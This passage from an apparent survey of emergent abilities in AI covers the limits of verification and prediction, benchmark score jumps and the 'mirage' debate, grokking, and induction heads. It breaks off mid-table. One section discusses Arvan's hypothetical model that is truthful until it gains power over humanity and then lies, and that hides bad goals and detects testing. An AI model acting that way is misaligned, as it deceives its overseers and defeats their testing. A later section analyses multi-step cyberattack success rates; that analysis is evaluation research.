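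Developers also choose which programs to build, and Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems from components with proven properties. They also describe a filter that checks each output with a "judge" program and substitutes a harmless reply if the judge rejects it. The combined system's output provably passes the judge's check, as long as both parts always stop. The judge itself is hard to write, because nobody has a program that recognises every harmful answer.

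A verifier could also give up completeness, rejecting some safe systems but never approving an unsafe one. Engineers already prove properties of restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions could not apply to a superintelligence, because it would need the state of the whole world as input to be useful. This is a good reason to doubt that proofs will soon cover general-purpose AI. It is a weaker objection to measurement, which aims for well-supported estimates rather than certainty.

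Fox also disputes the scope of Rice's theorem, which covers what a program computes but not how it computes it. For example, whether a machine has exactly 100 states is a non-trivial question that an algorithm can decide. If being "contained" depends partly on how a machine works, the theorem alone does not show that containment is undecidable.

None of these proofs depends on emergence. They also apply to accounting software that people wrote line by line, and that software can still be studied.

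### Predicting a smarter system

Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its ultimate goals. His proof is that a person who could predict all the system's decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter.

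The proof assumes that the person predicts the system's actions by thinking. Someone who ran an identical copy of the system on the same inputs could learn what it would do without being as clever as the system. Even if the argument works, it rules out only perfect prediction of every action. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance. He gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose developers did not know which moves it would make but correctly expected it to play to win.

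He also cites the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, grids of cells that follow simple rules. Some of these are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out exactly what they will do is to run them step by step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that even some irreducible systems become predictable when described at a coarser level. Krakauer and colleagues cite the same work to support their minimum requirement for emergence, that an emergent property must make prediction easier, which is the opposite of what the objection assumes.

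Yampolskiy concludes that completely safe AI is impossible, but that people can still make AI safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

### Different rules that fit the same evidence

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article in Scientific American, Arvan (2025) argues that researchers can never reliably establish that a language model is aligned. He compares two rules a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at a set date and time, and then to lie. Both rules fit everything the model does before that moment, so no earlier test can distinguish them.

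Arvan is right that a system's behaviour up to a given date is always logically consistent with some rule under which it behaves differently afterwards. But the same is true of bridges, medicines and people. This is the problem of induction, and science proceeds despite it because rules that fit the same observations need not be equally probable. To show that tests provide no evidence, Arvan would have to show that a rule leading to later treachery is as likely after good behaviour in tests as before it.

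He points out that a capable model with bad goals would have an incentive to hide them, and that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. He also notes that no one has tested how a model behaves with real power over humanity, because no model has had it. This is a serious gap in the evidence, and it would remain even if the number of possible situations were small.

The two rules might, however, require different mechanisms. A model that follows the treacherous rule needs some way to recognise when to act treacherously, and researchers might find that mechanism in the network before the model does so. Arvan rejects this hope, arguing that research into a network's workings also covers only a tiny share of possible situations. That objection is stronger against observing how a network responds to examples than against analysing its weights, because the developer has access to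 all of them. But nobody can yet interpret a large model's weights well enough to rule out such a mechanism.

Arvan proposes relying instead on police, military and social practices that deter misbehaviour, as societies do with people. But anyone designing a deterrent has to predict how the model will respond to it, using the same kind of limited evidence that Arvan considers inadequate.

### The case for studying emergence

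People who want to study emergence usually start from Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". According to Krakauer and colleagues, Anderson was interested in what happens when large collections of particles lose the symmetry of the laws that govern them. The laws governing the particles in a magnet, for example, favour no direction, but the magnet's north pole points one way. Physicists therefore describe the magnet with a new variable, its overall magnetisation. Anderson argued that each level of complexity needs its own research, even when scientists know the rules of the level below.

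McKenzie describes how scientists study emergence by combining experiments with theory and "toy models", which keep only the few features that seem essential. The best-known is the Ising model of a magnet, which explains how a material suddenly becomes magnetic as it cools. Small neural networks can play a similar role in AI, because researchers can retrain them many times and examine every weight.

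The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt applied Anderson's idea to AI in a series of blog posts called "More Is Different for AI". One of them, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, whether sudden or gradual. He gives the example of GPT-3, which nobody had specifically trained to translate. Its score on BLEU, a 100-point scale that compares a translation with human ones, rose from 5 to 25 between the models with 100 million and 400 million parameters.

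Steinhardt concludes that simply extending past trends is a poor way to predict AI. He lists four major shifts, which he dates to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and expects trends to break more and more often. The list is weak evidence that such breaks are becoming more frequent. He concedes that it probably reflects selection and recency bias. Also, cheaper storage and faster computers caused the two earliest shifts, which were changes in how people built AI rather than new abilities in a model.

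Steinhardt recommends giving philosophical reasoning about future systems far more weight alongside data. When one reader objected that all his evidence for sudden change came from data, Steinhardt replied that both approaches have strengths and that he was not ranking one above the other.

In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues listed monitoring for unexpected abilities among the unsolved problems in AI safety. Like testing before release, monitoring does not require predicting which abilities will emerge.

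### Four tests of a workable subject

Emergence is a workable research topic only if researchers can define particular emergent behaviours operationally, reproduce them under controlled conditions, predict them and change them by intervention.

An operational definition states what to measure and what result would count, before anyone looks at the data. For a jump in arithmetic, it might specify 1,000 three-digit sums and a score at least 20 percentage points above the trend in smaller models. Two teams with the same models should then agree on whether a jump occurred. Abilities are easier to define this way than dispositions, though Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did so for several mild dispositions.

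To reproduce a behaviour under control, researchers train models repeatedly and vary one factor at a time, such as the data or the random seed. They can do this with small networks, where they have produced abrupt learning many times, but it is much harder at the largest scale because each training run is so expensive. A result from small networks supports a claim about a large one only if the same causes operate in both.

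A useful prediction specifies the ability, the model size and the expected score before training finishes, and it must be more accurate than a simple guess such as "the trend will continue". Steinhardt offered to bet that more sudden shifts would come. He might well have won, but a developer could not have learned from such a bet which ability to prepare for.

A pattern inside a network may accompany an ability without producing it, so researchers test its role by changing or disabling it. If a model adds by using a particular internal procedure, disabling that procedure should damage its addition and leave unrelated abilities mostly intact. In the Othello network, researchers can edit the internal representation of the board so that a piece changes colour, then check whether the network's next move is legal on the altered board.

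## Jumps in benchmark scores and how scoring rules produce them

Most of the evidence that abilities appear suddenly comes from graphs of benchmark scores against model size. In some, the score stays near zero or near the level of guessing for several model sizes, then rises steeply. Researchers collected dozens of such curves between 2020 and 2022. In 2023, a team at Stanford University argued that the scoring rules had produced many of these jumps.

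### Arithmetic in GPT-3

The best-known jump is in GPT-3's arithmetic. OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* tested the model on 2,000 random examples of each type of arithmetic problem, with solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting). An answer earned credit only if it was exactly right.

The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit addition and subtraction about half the time and every other type of arithmetic problem less than 10% of the time. The largest, with 175 billion, scored 100% on two-digit addition and 94.2% on three-digit subtraction, but only about 25% with four-digit numbers and 9–10% with five-digit numbers.

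The researchers checked whether the largest model had memorised the answers. They searched its training data for the three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was computing answers rather than recalling them. The ability therefore seems genuine, but OpenAI had no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the graph does not show how abruptly the ability appeared.

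### Breakthroughness and linearity

BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, introduced two numbers for describing such curves. As Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, "breakthroughness" measures emergence and "linearity" measures a smooth response to scale. If y₁, y₂, ... are the scores of a family's models from smallest to largest, then

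breakthroughness = ±(highest score − lowest score) / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²).

The sign is positive if the highest-scoring model is larger than the lowest-scoring one. Linearity uses the mean of the squared steps instead of the median. One very large step raises the mean a lot but barely changes the median, so a curve with a jump has high breakthroughness and low linearity.

Suppose four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so breakthroughness is 85/10 = 8.5 and linearity is about 2.1. If the scores had risen from 5% to 90% in equal steps, both would be 3.

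Breakthroughness is a crude measure. It depends on how many models the researchers tested, and it becomes enormous if most of the models score almost zero, because the median step between scores is then tiny. According to Berti and colleagues, BIG-bench's creators also noticed that some jumps disappeared when they gave partial credit.

### The 2022 survey

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered scattered examples of emergence in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They counted an ability as emergent if models performed about as well as guessing below some scale and clearly better above it. They measured scale mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOPs) used in training. Their examples came from several model families, including OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla.

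| Ability | Model family | Parameters at emergence | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Maths word problems, with written reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
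| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Truthful answers to questions chosen to mislead GPT-3 | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The compute at which the abilities in the table emerged varies by a factor of about 28,000, so they did not all appear at a single scale. The definition of emergence is also loose. Three-digit addition is listed as emerging in the 13-billion-parameter model, which got only 8% of the additions right, because guessing would have scored almost nothing.

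Two of the researchers also sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They judged that 67, about a third, showed emergence, 25 of them with GPT-3 or LaMDA and the other 42 only with PaLM. Performance improved smoothly on another 58, and no model beat guessing on 45. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, often because the results were noisy.

Sorting the tasks required judgement. BIG-bench's creators had described the "periodic elements" task as having high breakthroughness, but Wei and colleagues classed it as smooth. They also found no clear rule for which kinds of task show jumps. A relatively low share of arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent, although the most famous example came from arithmetic.

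The scale at which an ability appears also varies between models. On one BIG-bench arithmetic test, GPT-3 models first scored above zero at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA models at 68 billion. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 tasks where larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, perhaps because of better training data. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), three later models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition. Such models train on far more text than GPT-3 did, so a low parameter count does not rule out an ability.

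### How exact-match scoring produces a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, showed how steady improvement can look like a jump. They start by supposing that a model's loss per token falls smoothly with its number of parameters N, for example as a power law:

loss = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative.

Because loss is a negative logarithm, the probability that the model gives to the right token is

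p = e^(−loss),

which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows.

Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and that the model earns credit only if all of them are right. This is a threshold metric, a score that gives no credit until the whole answer is correct. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that the whole answer is right is p multiplied by itself L times:

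exact-match score ≈ p^L.

A researcher could instead count the wrong tokens, of which there are L(1 − p) on average. For an answer of ten tokens, the two ways of scoring give very different pictures:

| Probability that each token is right | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

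When p rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the model's errors fall from five to two on average, but its exact-match score is still only 11%. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 removes just one and a half more errors but adds 49 percentage points to the score. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores might think the model had suddenly learned the task, even though it had been improving all along.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of independence is false. In a sum, for example, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. When errors cluster like this, a model with a given p gets more whole answers right than the formula predicts. If every answer were either entirely right or entirely wrong, a model with p = 0.90 would score 90% instead of 35%. The formula can therefore indicate the shape of the curve but not exact scores.

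Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the model only has to pick one option. The usual rule gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and no credit otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the score from zero to one. If a family of models crosses this threshold on many questions at about the same model size, a tiny change in the probabilities makes its benchmark score jump.

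### What a small test hides

A small test cannot reliably distinguish a low true score on a hard task from a score of zero. If a model has a probability of p = 0.50 of getting each token right, it will get about one in 1,000 ten-token answers fully right. It would then score zero on a test of 100 questions about 91% of the time. Even a test as large as OpenAI's, with 2,000 questions, would miss the ability about 14% of the time. A test of 10,000 questions should show about ten correct answers.

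Weaker models are even harder to tell apart. If p is 0.30, the model succeeds about six times in a million attempts. A developer who tested models with p = 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 on 100 questions each would probably score all three at zero and conclude that scale made no difference. If the next model had p = 0.90, the ability would seem to have appeared suddenly.

Some of the tests used as evidence of emergence were small. One BIG-bench task that Wei and colleagues examined closely, a set of logical arguments, had only 32 questions, so a single answer changed the score by about three percentage points.

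Large surveys risk finding jumps that are not there. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families. That makes tens of thousands of combinations, so a few curves will probably look abrupt by chance.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Under exact match, the score jumped for answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each one. By this measure, performance improved steadily with model size.

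Two further predictions from the formula held. When the researchers generated more problems, every model scored above chance even under exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers grew longer, as p^L implies.

Because the outputs stayed the same and only the marking changed, this experiment shows that the scoring rule affects the shape of the curve. It is weaker evidence that the underlying improvement was smooth. The largest model was 26 times the size of the next largest, and a curve through four points can't show what happened between them. Berti and colleagues add that the supposedly smooth curves contain irregularities, and that nobody ran a statistical test of how well the mathematical model fitted them. They also object to edit distance as a measure of arithmetic, because if the right answer is 9724, the answer 2724 needs only one digit changed but is wrong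 by 7,000.

The second test surveyed BIG-bench's scoring rules. Jumps that came from the models should appear under any reasonable metric. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible jumps. In a separate hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under exact match or the multiple-choice rule.

The 92% would be weaker evidence if most BIG-bench tasks used those two rules anyway. Berti and colleagues also think the survey's threshold, a breakthroughness score above 100, was too high. The example above, in which a family jumps from 20% to 90%, scores only 8.5.

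Schaeffer and colleagues avoided both problems with a more direct comparison. They took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA models' scores had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score. For a question with two possible outcomes, this is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model assigns to the right answer. It is 0.26 when that probability is 0.49 and 0.24 when it is 0.51, so the score barely changes as the probability passes one half. The jumps disappeared, although the comparison covered only a few tasks and one model family.

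For the third test, the team deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as network size increased. When they counted the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. The team produced similar jumps in networks that read handwritten digits and characters by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

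These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump in scores when the underlying performance improves smoothly, but they cannot establish that a scoring rule caused any particular jump in a language model.

The paper claims only that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and leaves open that others may be real. Schaeffer went further in an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

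### How fast the underlying skill must improve

The formula also allows a check on whether ordinary scaling laws are enough to explain GPT-3's jump in addition. Taking logarithms of p^L gives

ln(exact-match score) = −L × loss.

For answers of the same length, the ratio of two models' losses therefore equals the ratio of the logarithms of their scores. On three-digit addition, GPT-3's score rose from 8% to 80% between the two largest models. The natural logarithms of these scores are −2.53 and −0.22, so the loss on these answers must have fallen about elevenfold, while training compute rose about fourteenfold.

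General loss falls far more slowly than that. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of −0.050 for compute, so a fourteenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by only 0.88. If the loss on addition had fallen at that rate, the score would have risen from 8% to about 11%.

Exact-match scoring and a smooth scaling law for general text are therefore not enough to explain the jump that OpenAI saw. The largest model must have improved much faster at addition than at predicting text in general. That improvement may still have been gradual, as Schaeffer and colleagues believe, but a developer could not have predicted its speed from the general scaling law.

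Longer answers don't make the rise in scores steeper. If loss is a power law in model size, plotting p^L against the logarithm of size gives a curve of the same shape for every answer length L. Increasing L only moves the curve to the right, so the rise occurs at larger model sizes and more of the smaller models score near zero, which makes the rise more surprising.

The derivation has another gap. It treats p as the probability that the model assigns to the right token, but many tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most likely token. A token with a probability of 0.28 might rank first or third, and greedy decoding produces it only if it ranks first.

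In *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often models ranked the correct next token first. They tested 24 models from four families on four text datasets. The negative logarithm of that frequency fell as a power law with model size, and the fit was about as good as for ordinary loss. They then raised the frequency to the power of N to estimate the chance of getting N tokens in a row right. The estimate followed a smooth S-shaped curve as model size increased, and it closely matched the data.

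Their result extends the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues to greedy decoding. But the exponent was below 0.1, so improvement on ordinary text was again slow. At that rate, going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters would raise an 8% score to at most 14%. The steep rise in GPT-3's addition scores still needs an explanation specific to addition.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

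Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection about metrics. They rescored three BIG-bench tasks that require written answers, using every metric the benchmark provided, including some that give partial credit. Scores on all three still jumped, so they concluded that exact-match scoring could not fully explain the jumps.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that some partial-credit metrics can also change abruptly. BLEU, the translation score behind one of Steinhardt's examples of sudden change, compares runs of up to four words with a reference text. A perfect three-word translation can score zero because it contains no run of four words. In simulations, BLEU fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly, so a jump in BLEU is weak evidence of a jump in skill.

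Jumps that also appear in smooth metrics are harder to attribute to all-or-nothing scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measures performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks, the English MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, at many points during training, using accuracy, the probability given to the right answer and the Brier score. All three began to improve markedly only once the general loss had fallen below a certain level. In the LaMDA results, by contrast, the Brier score removed the jumps, so the effect of switching to a smooth metric varies across tasks and models.

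*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) offers a clue to what happens when a score jumps. It compares 12 BIG-bench tasks that improved steadily with 6 that showed a breakthrough. On the breakthrough tasks, performance rose sharply when the model's perplexity (e^loss) on general text fell below 8, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.1. At the same point, the two largest models began to distinguish the right answer options from the wrong ones.

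Wei and colleagues saw a similar pattern on three multiple-choice tasks. The loss on the correct answers fell steadily, even in small models that did no better than guessing. The loss on the wrong answers fell too, and the two began to diverge only at the scale where accuracy rose. Much of the earlier improvement, which looks like hidden progress, may therefore have come from better prediction of that kind of text, with little progress in telling right answers from wrong ones.

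A smooth fall in the loss on correct answers does not prove that a model is gradually learning the task. Multiple-choice scores depend on the gap between the probabilities the model gives to right and wrong options, and that gap can stay near zero for a long time before it grows. This weakens one common argument against emergence.

Other evidence comes from tasks that researchers design themselves. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. A network with too few layers fails under any scoring rule. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that every jump comes from the metric. It is less clear how many everyday abilities have such a strict requirement.

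Berti and colleagues also describe experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. Models below a certain size learned almost nothing from the biographies, while larger ones learned them, and the change was visible in the loss itself. Zhao and colleagues found that training runs differing only in their random seed can split into a group that succeeds and a group that fails.

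A much larger survey by Sun and Wang (2025), reported by Berti and colleagues, found no sharp jumps. It covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. The score curves were continuous on all twelve, although they often rose and fell in waves. This suggests that jumps are not typical of language models as a population. But pooling many model families can hide jumps, because steep curves that rise at different model sizes average out to a gradual one.

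Averaging over questions can have the reverse effect and create a jump. According to Berti and colleagues, Wu and Lo (2024) divided benchmark questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions first fell and then rose, while scores on easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. For a while the two trends cancelled out and the total stayed flat. Once both were rising, the total climbed suddenly. A researcher could find these hidden changes by plotting the easy and hard questions separately, without changing how any answer is marked.

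The evidence supports a limited version of the mirage argument. Scoring rules exaggerate many jumps and may create some entirely. Other jumps remain when researchers look at probabilities or loss, usually as a bend in the curve where slow improvement becomes fast. A bend is less mysterious than a leap from nothing, but a developer who has tested only the models before the bend can still be surprised by how well later ones perform.

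### When only complete success counts

Even a jump that comes entirely from the scoring rule can matter in practice. A user who asks for the sum of two numbers has no use for an answer with most of the digits right, and a program with one wrong line may not run. In such cases, people want output that would score as an exact match, and edit distance measures the model's progress towards it.

The same is true of harmful tasks. Suppose a cyberattack requires ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a model completes each one independently with the same probability. If that probability rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the attack's chance of success rises from 11% to 60%. Gradual improvement at each step has therefore increased the risk more than fivefold.

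Real attacks do not follow this formula exactly. An attacker may be able to correct a mistake partway through or have a person do a difficult step, and either would make success likely at a lower level of skill. A partly successful attack can also do damage.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, but someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, provided that each attempt takes few resources and failure does not raise an alarm. At a success rate of 11%, ten attempts give a 69% chance. The danger from such attackers therefore arises earlier than a graph of single-attempt scores suggests.

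Exact-match scoring matters for inability arguments because a model can score zero whether it gets half of the tokens right or none. A model that gets half right may be much closer to success, so the two cases should have different safety margins. Testers can distinguish them by recording success at each step and by running enough trials to detect rare successes. Some forecasts of larger models' abilities are also based on these finer measurements.

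Schaeffer and colleagues recommend smooth metrics, or else a large test set, for predicting how performance will change with scale. They also accept that the best metric may depend on what people value. A safety team needs a smooth metric to see how a skill is developing and a threshold metric to judge what the model can already do.

### Are the abilities just in-context learning?

Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed another explanation, in which how researchers prompt a model matters more than how they score its answers. In few-shot prompting, a model sees several solved examples and continues the pattern without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. They argue that many supposedly separate emergent abilities are this one ability applied to different tasks.

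Berti and colleagues describe how Lu and colleagues tested four model families, GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon, on 22 tasks. Without solved examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on nearly all of the tasks. The two exceptions were a quiz on Hindu mythology, which depends on memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is essential for the emergent abilities that require reasoning. They also argued that training a model to follow instructions improves its scores without giving it genuine reasoning.

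GPT-3's results partly support them. The model's scores depended heavily on whether the prompt contained examples, as the figures in *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022) show:

| Task for the largest GPT-3 model | No examples | Several examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 100.0% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 80.4% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 29.2% |

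The effect was even larger on artificial word puzzles. In one, the model had to recover a word with a random punctuation mark or space inserted between its letters. It solved 8% of these puzzles with no examples and 67% with examples. OpenAI's researchers thought the model was learning such tasks from the prompt, since the puzzles were unlikely to appear in its training data.

But the examples cannot be the only source of the ability. Without any examples, the largest GPT-3 model still solved a third of the three-digit addition problems, and it did significantly better on arithmetic than any smaller GPT-3 model did with examples. If the ability came entirely from the prompt, the smaller models should have benefited just as much.

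An experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), also described by Berti and colleagues, gives firmer evidence that in-context learning plays a causal role. They continued training Llama 2 7B, a mainly English model, to adapt it to other languages, including Basque. They trained one version only on text in the new language and another on a mix that included 20% English. The two became almost equally good at predicting text in the new language, but the first quickly lost most of its ability to learn from examples in its prompt. It ended up scoring as much as seven points lower on multiple-choice tests. In Basque, only the version trained with English improved suddenly, by eight points.

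Lu and colleagues trace some of the jumps to a shared cause, in-context learning. They do not explain why in-context learning improves with scale, and that ability is itself emergent in the broad sense. Berti and colleagues question whether Lu and colleagues' negative results apply to newer models, which have done far better on reasoning tests. Failures without examples in the prompt also show only how the tested models performed with those particular prompts.

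This explanation is less reassuring for safety than it might seem. If a model needs solved examples to do something harmful, a developer who tests it without them will underestimate what it can do. People who want to misuse the model can write the examples themselves if they can do simpler versions of the task. Providing solved examples is a form of elicitation, so an ability that appears only with them is one that testers have overlooked in the current model.

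## Abrupt learning inside a training run: causes and early warnings

Scoring rules cannot explain every sudden change. In some training runs, the loss itself barely moves for thousands of steps and then falls sharply. Loss is already a smooth metric, so rescoring the model's answers does not remove the drop. The clearest evidence comes from small networks.

### Grokking and hidden progress

One of the best-studied transitions is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They trained one network on half of the division table modulo 97. It got almost all of those entries right within 1,000 steps but took nearly a million to do as well on the other half,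 where it improved very little before step 100,000.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a similar network that had learned to give the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. They found that it turns each number into an angle and adds by rotating around a circle, which makes the wrap-around automatic. For each possible answer c, it computes

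cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113 for a whole number k.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, but is almost as high for some wrong answers. The network therefore adds the cosines for five frequencies k, and only the right answer has a cosine of 1 at all five. When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's output, the network did no better than guessing. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance.

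Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished method, they looked for it in copies of the network saved during training. They calculated a "restricted" loss by keeping only the five frequencies, to measure how well the general method would do alone. They also calculated an "excluded" loss on the training examples by removing those frequencies, to measure how well memorisation would do alone.

| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new sums | What the network is doing |
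|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high | Memorising the examples |
| 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays flat | Building the general method |
| 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly | Discarding what it memorised |

The general method was therefore largely in place before the loss on new sums fell. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a routine part of training that steadily shrinks the weights. The general method needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so weight decay favours it. On this task, the networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar.

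Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found the same pattern in networks learning a parity task. The network is given a row of random bits and must work out whether the number of 1s in a few particular positions is odd or even, without being told which positions matter. With 50 positions, of which 3 matter, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. A network that uses only two of the three correct positions still does no better than guessing at random.

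The error stays near 50% for a long time and then collapses, but the largest change in any single weight since the start of training grew gradually while the error was flat. Barak and colleagues traced this growth to the training signal, which is slightly stronger for the positions that matter, a difference that training amplifies step by step. For a simplified network, they proved that nearly all of the time before success passes with an error of at least 49%. Two other results suggest that the network does not find the right set of positions by luck. In a random search some runs would succeed almost at once, and none did in a million trials. Runs that started from the same weights also took similar times, even when they saw different data.

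These results explain much about the transitions, but only after they have happened. Nanda and colleagues needed the five frequencies of the finished network to calculate their measures. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, researchers typically analyse the completed mechanism and then look for it at earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict when the transition would come.

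Grokking also depends on the training setup. With enough examples, loss falls on the training sums and on new sums at the same time. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced grokking in image, language and molecule tasks, and eliminated it in arithmetic-like tasks where it normally occurs.

### Induction heads

A language model's training loss can also change abruptly without the model memorising anything first. The best-known example involves in-context learning, which Lu and colleagues proposed as the source of many apparent jumps.

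A transformer's attention heads set how much the processing of one token draws on each earlier token. An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a story, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attaches to each token a copy of the one before it. The induction head can then find the token with "Mrs" attached, which is "Dursley", and copy it into the prediction.

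Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In-context learning improved in the same window. The researchers measured it as how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text, which has more context to draw on, than on the 50th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and the change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

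Several experiments suggest that induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning. Models with a single layer cannot form normal induction heads, and they never developed much in-context learning. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough, single-layer models developed it too. Disabling the induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all of their in-context learning. For large models the evidence is only correlational, and for some of them the researchers had just 15 snapshots of training. The researchers also noted that the models may have learned to combine layers in general at the same time as they formed induction heads, so other mechanisms could have contributed to the improvement.

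*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes the same transition in a simpler task, where the network has to choose one of five labels, two of which appear in the prompt. Training stalled once the network had learned to pick at random between those two. Then, as induction heads formed, the loss dropped suddenly to almost zero and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that breakthroughs happen often throughout training but are hidden when the loss is averaged across examples. By grouping examples whose loss changes similarly, they found hidden breakthroughs in arithmetic and English text.

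*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that a simple equation predicts the timing of the induction transition from the batch size (how many texts the model processes per step) and the length of the texts. Model size made no difference. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a simplified version of the problem, the time to the transition grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

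### Why identical models turn out differently

Chance affects whether a model learns an ability. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes, varying only the random seed within each size. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with some help tracking digit positions, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

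As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trains only one model per size will usually see something close to the most common result, and so may report a jump.

A worked example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that a run that learns the ability scores 90% and a run that does not scores 2%:

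| Model size | Chance that a run learns the ability | Average score over many runs | Most likely score of a single run |
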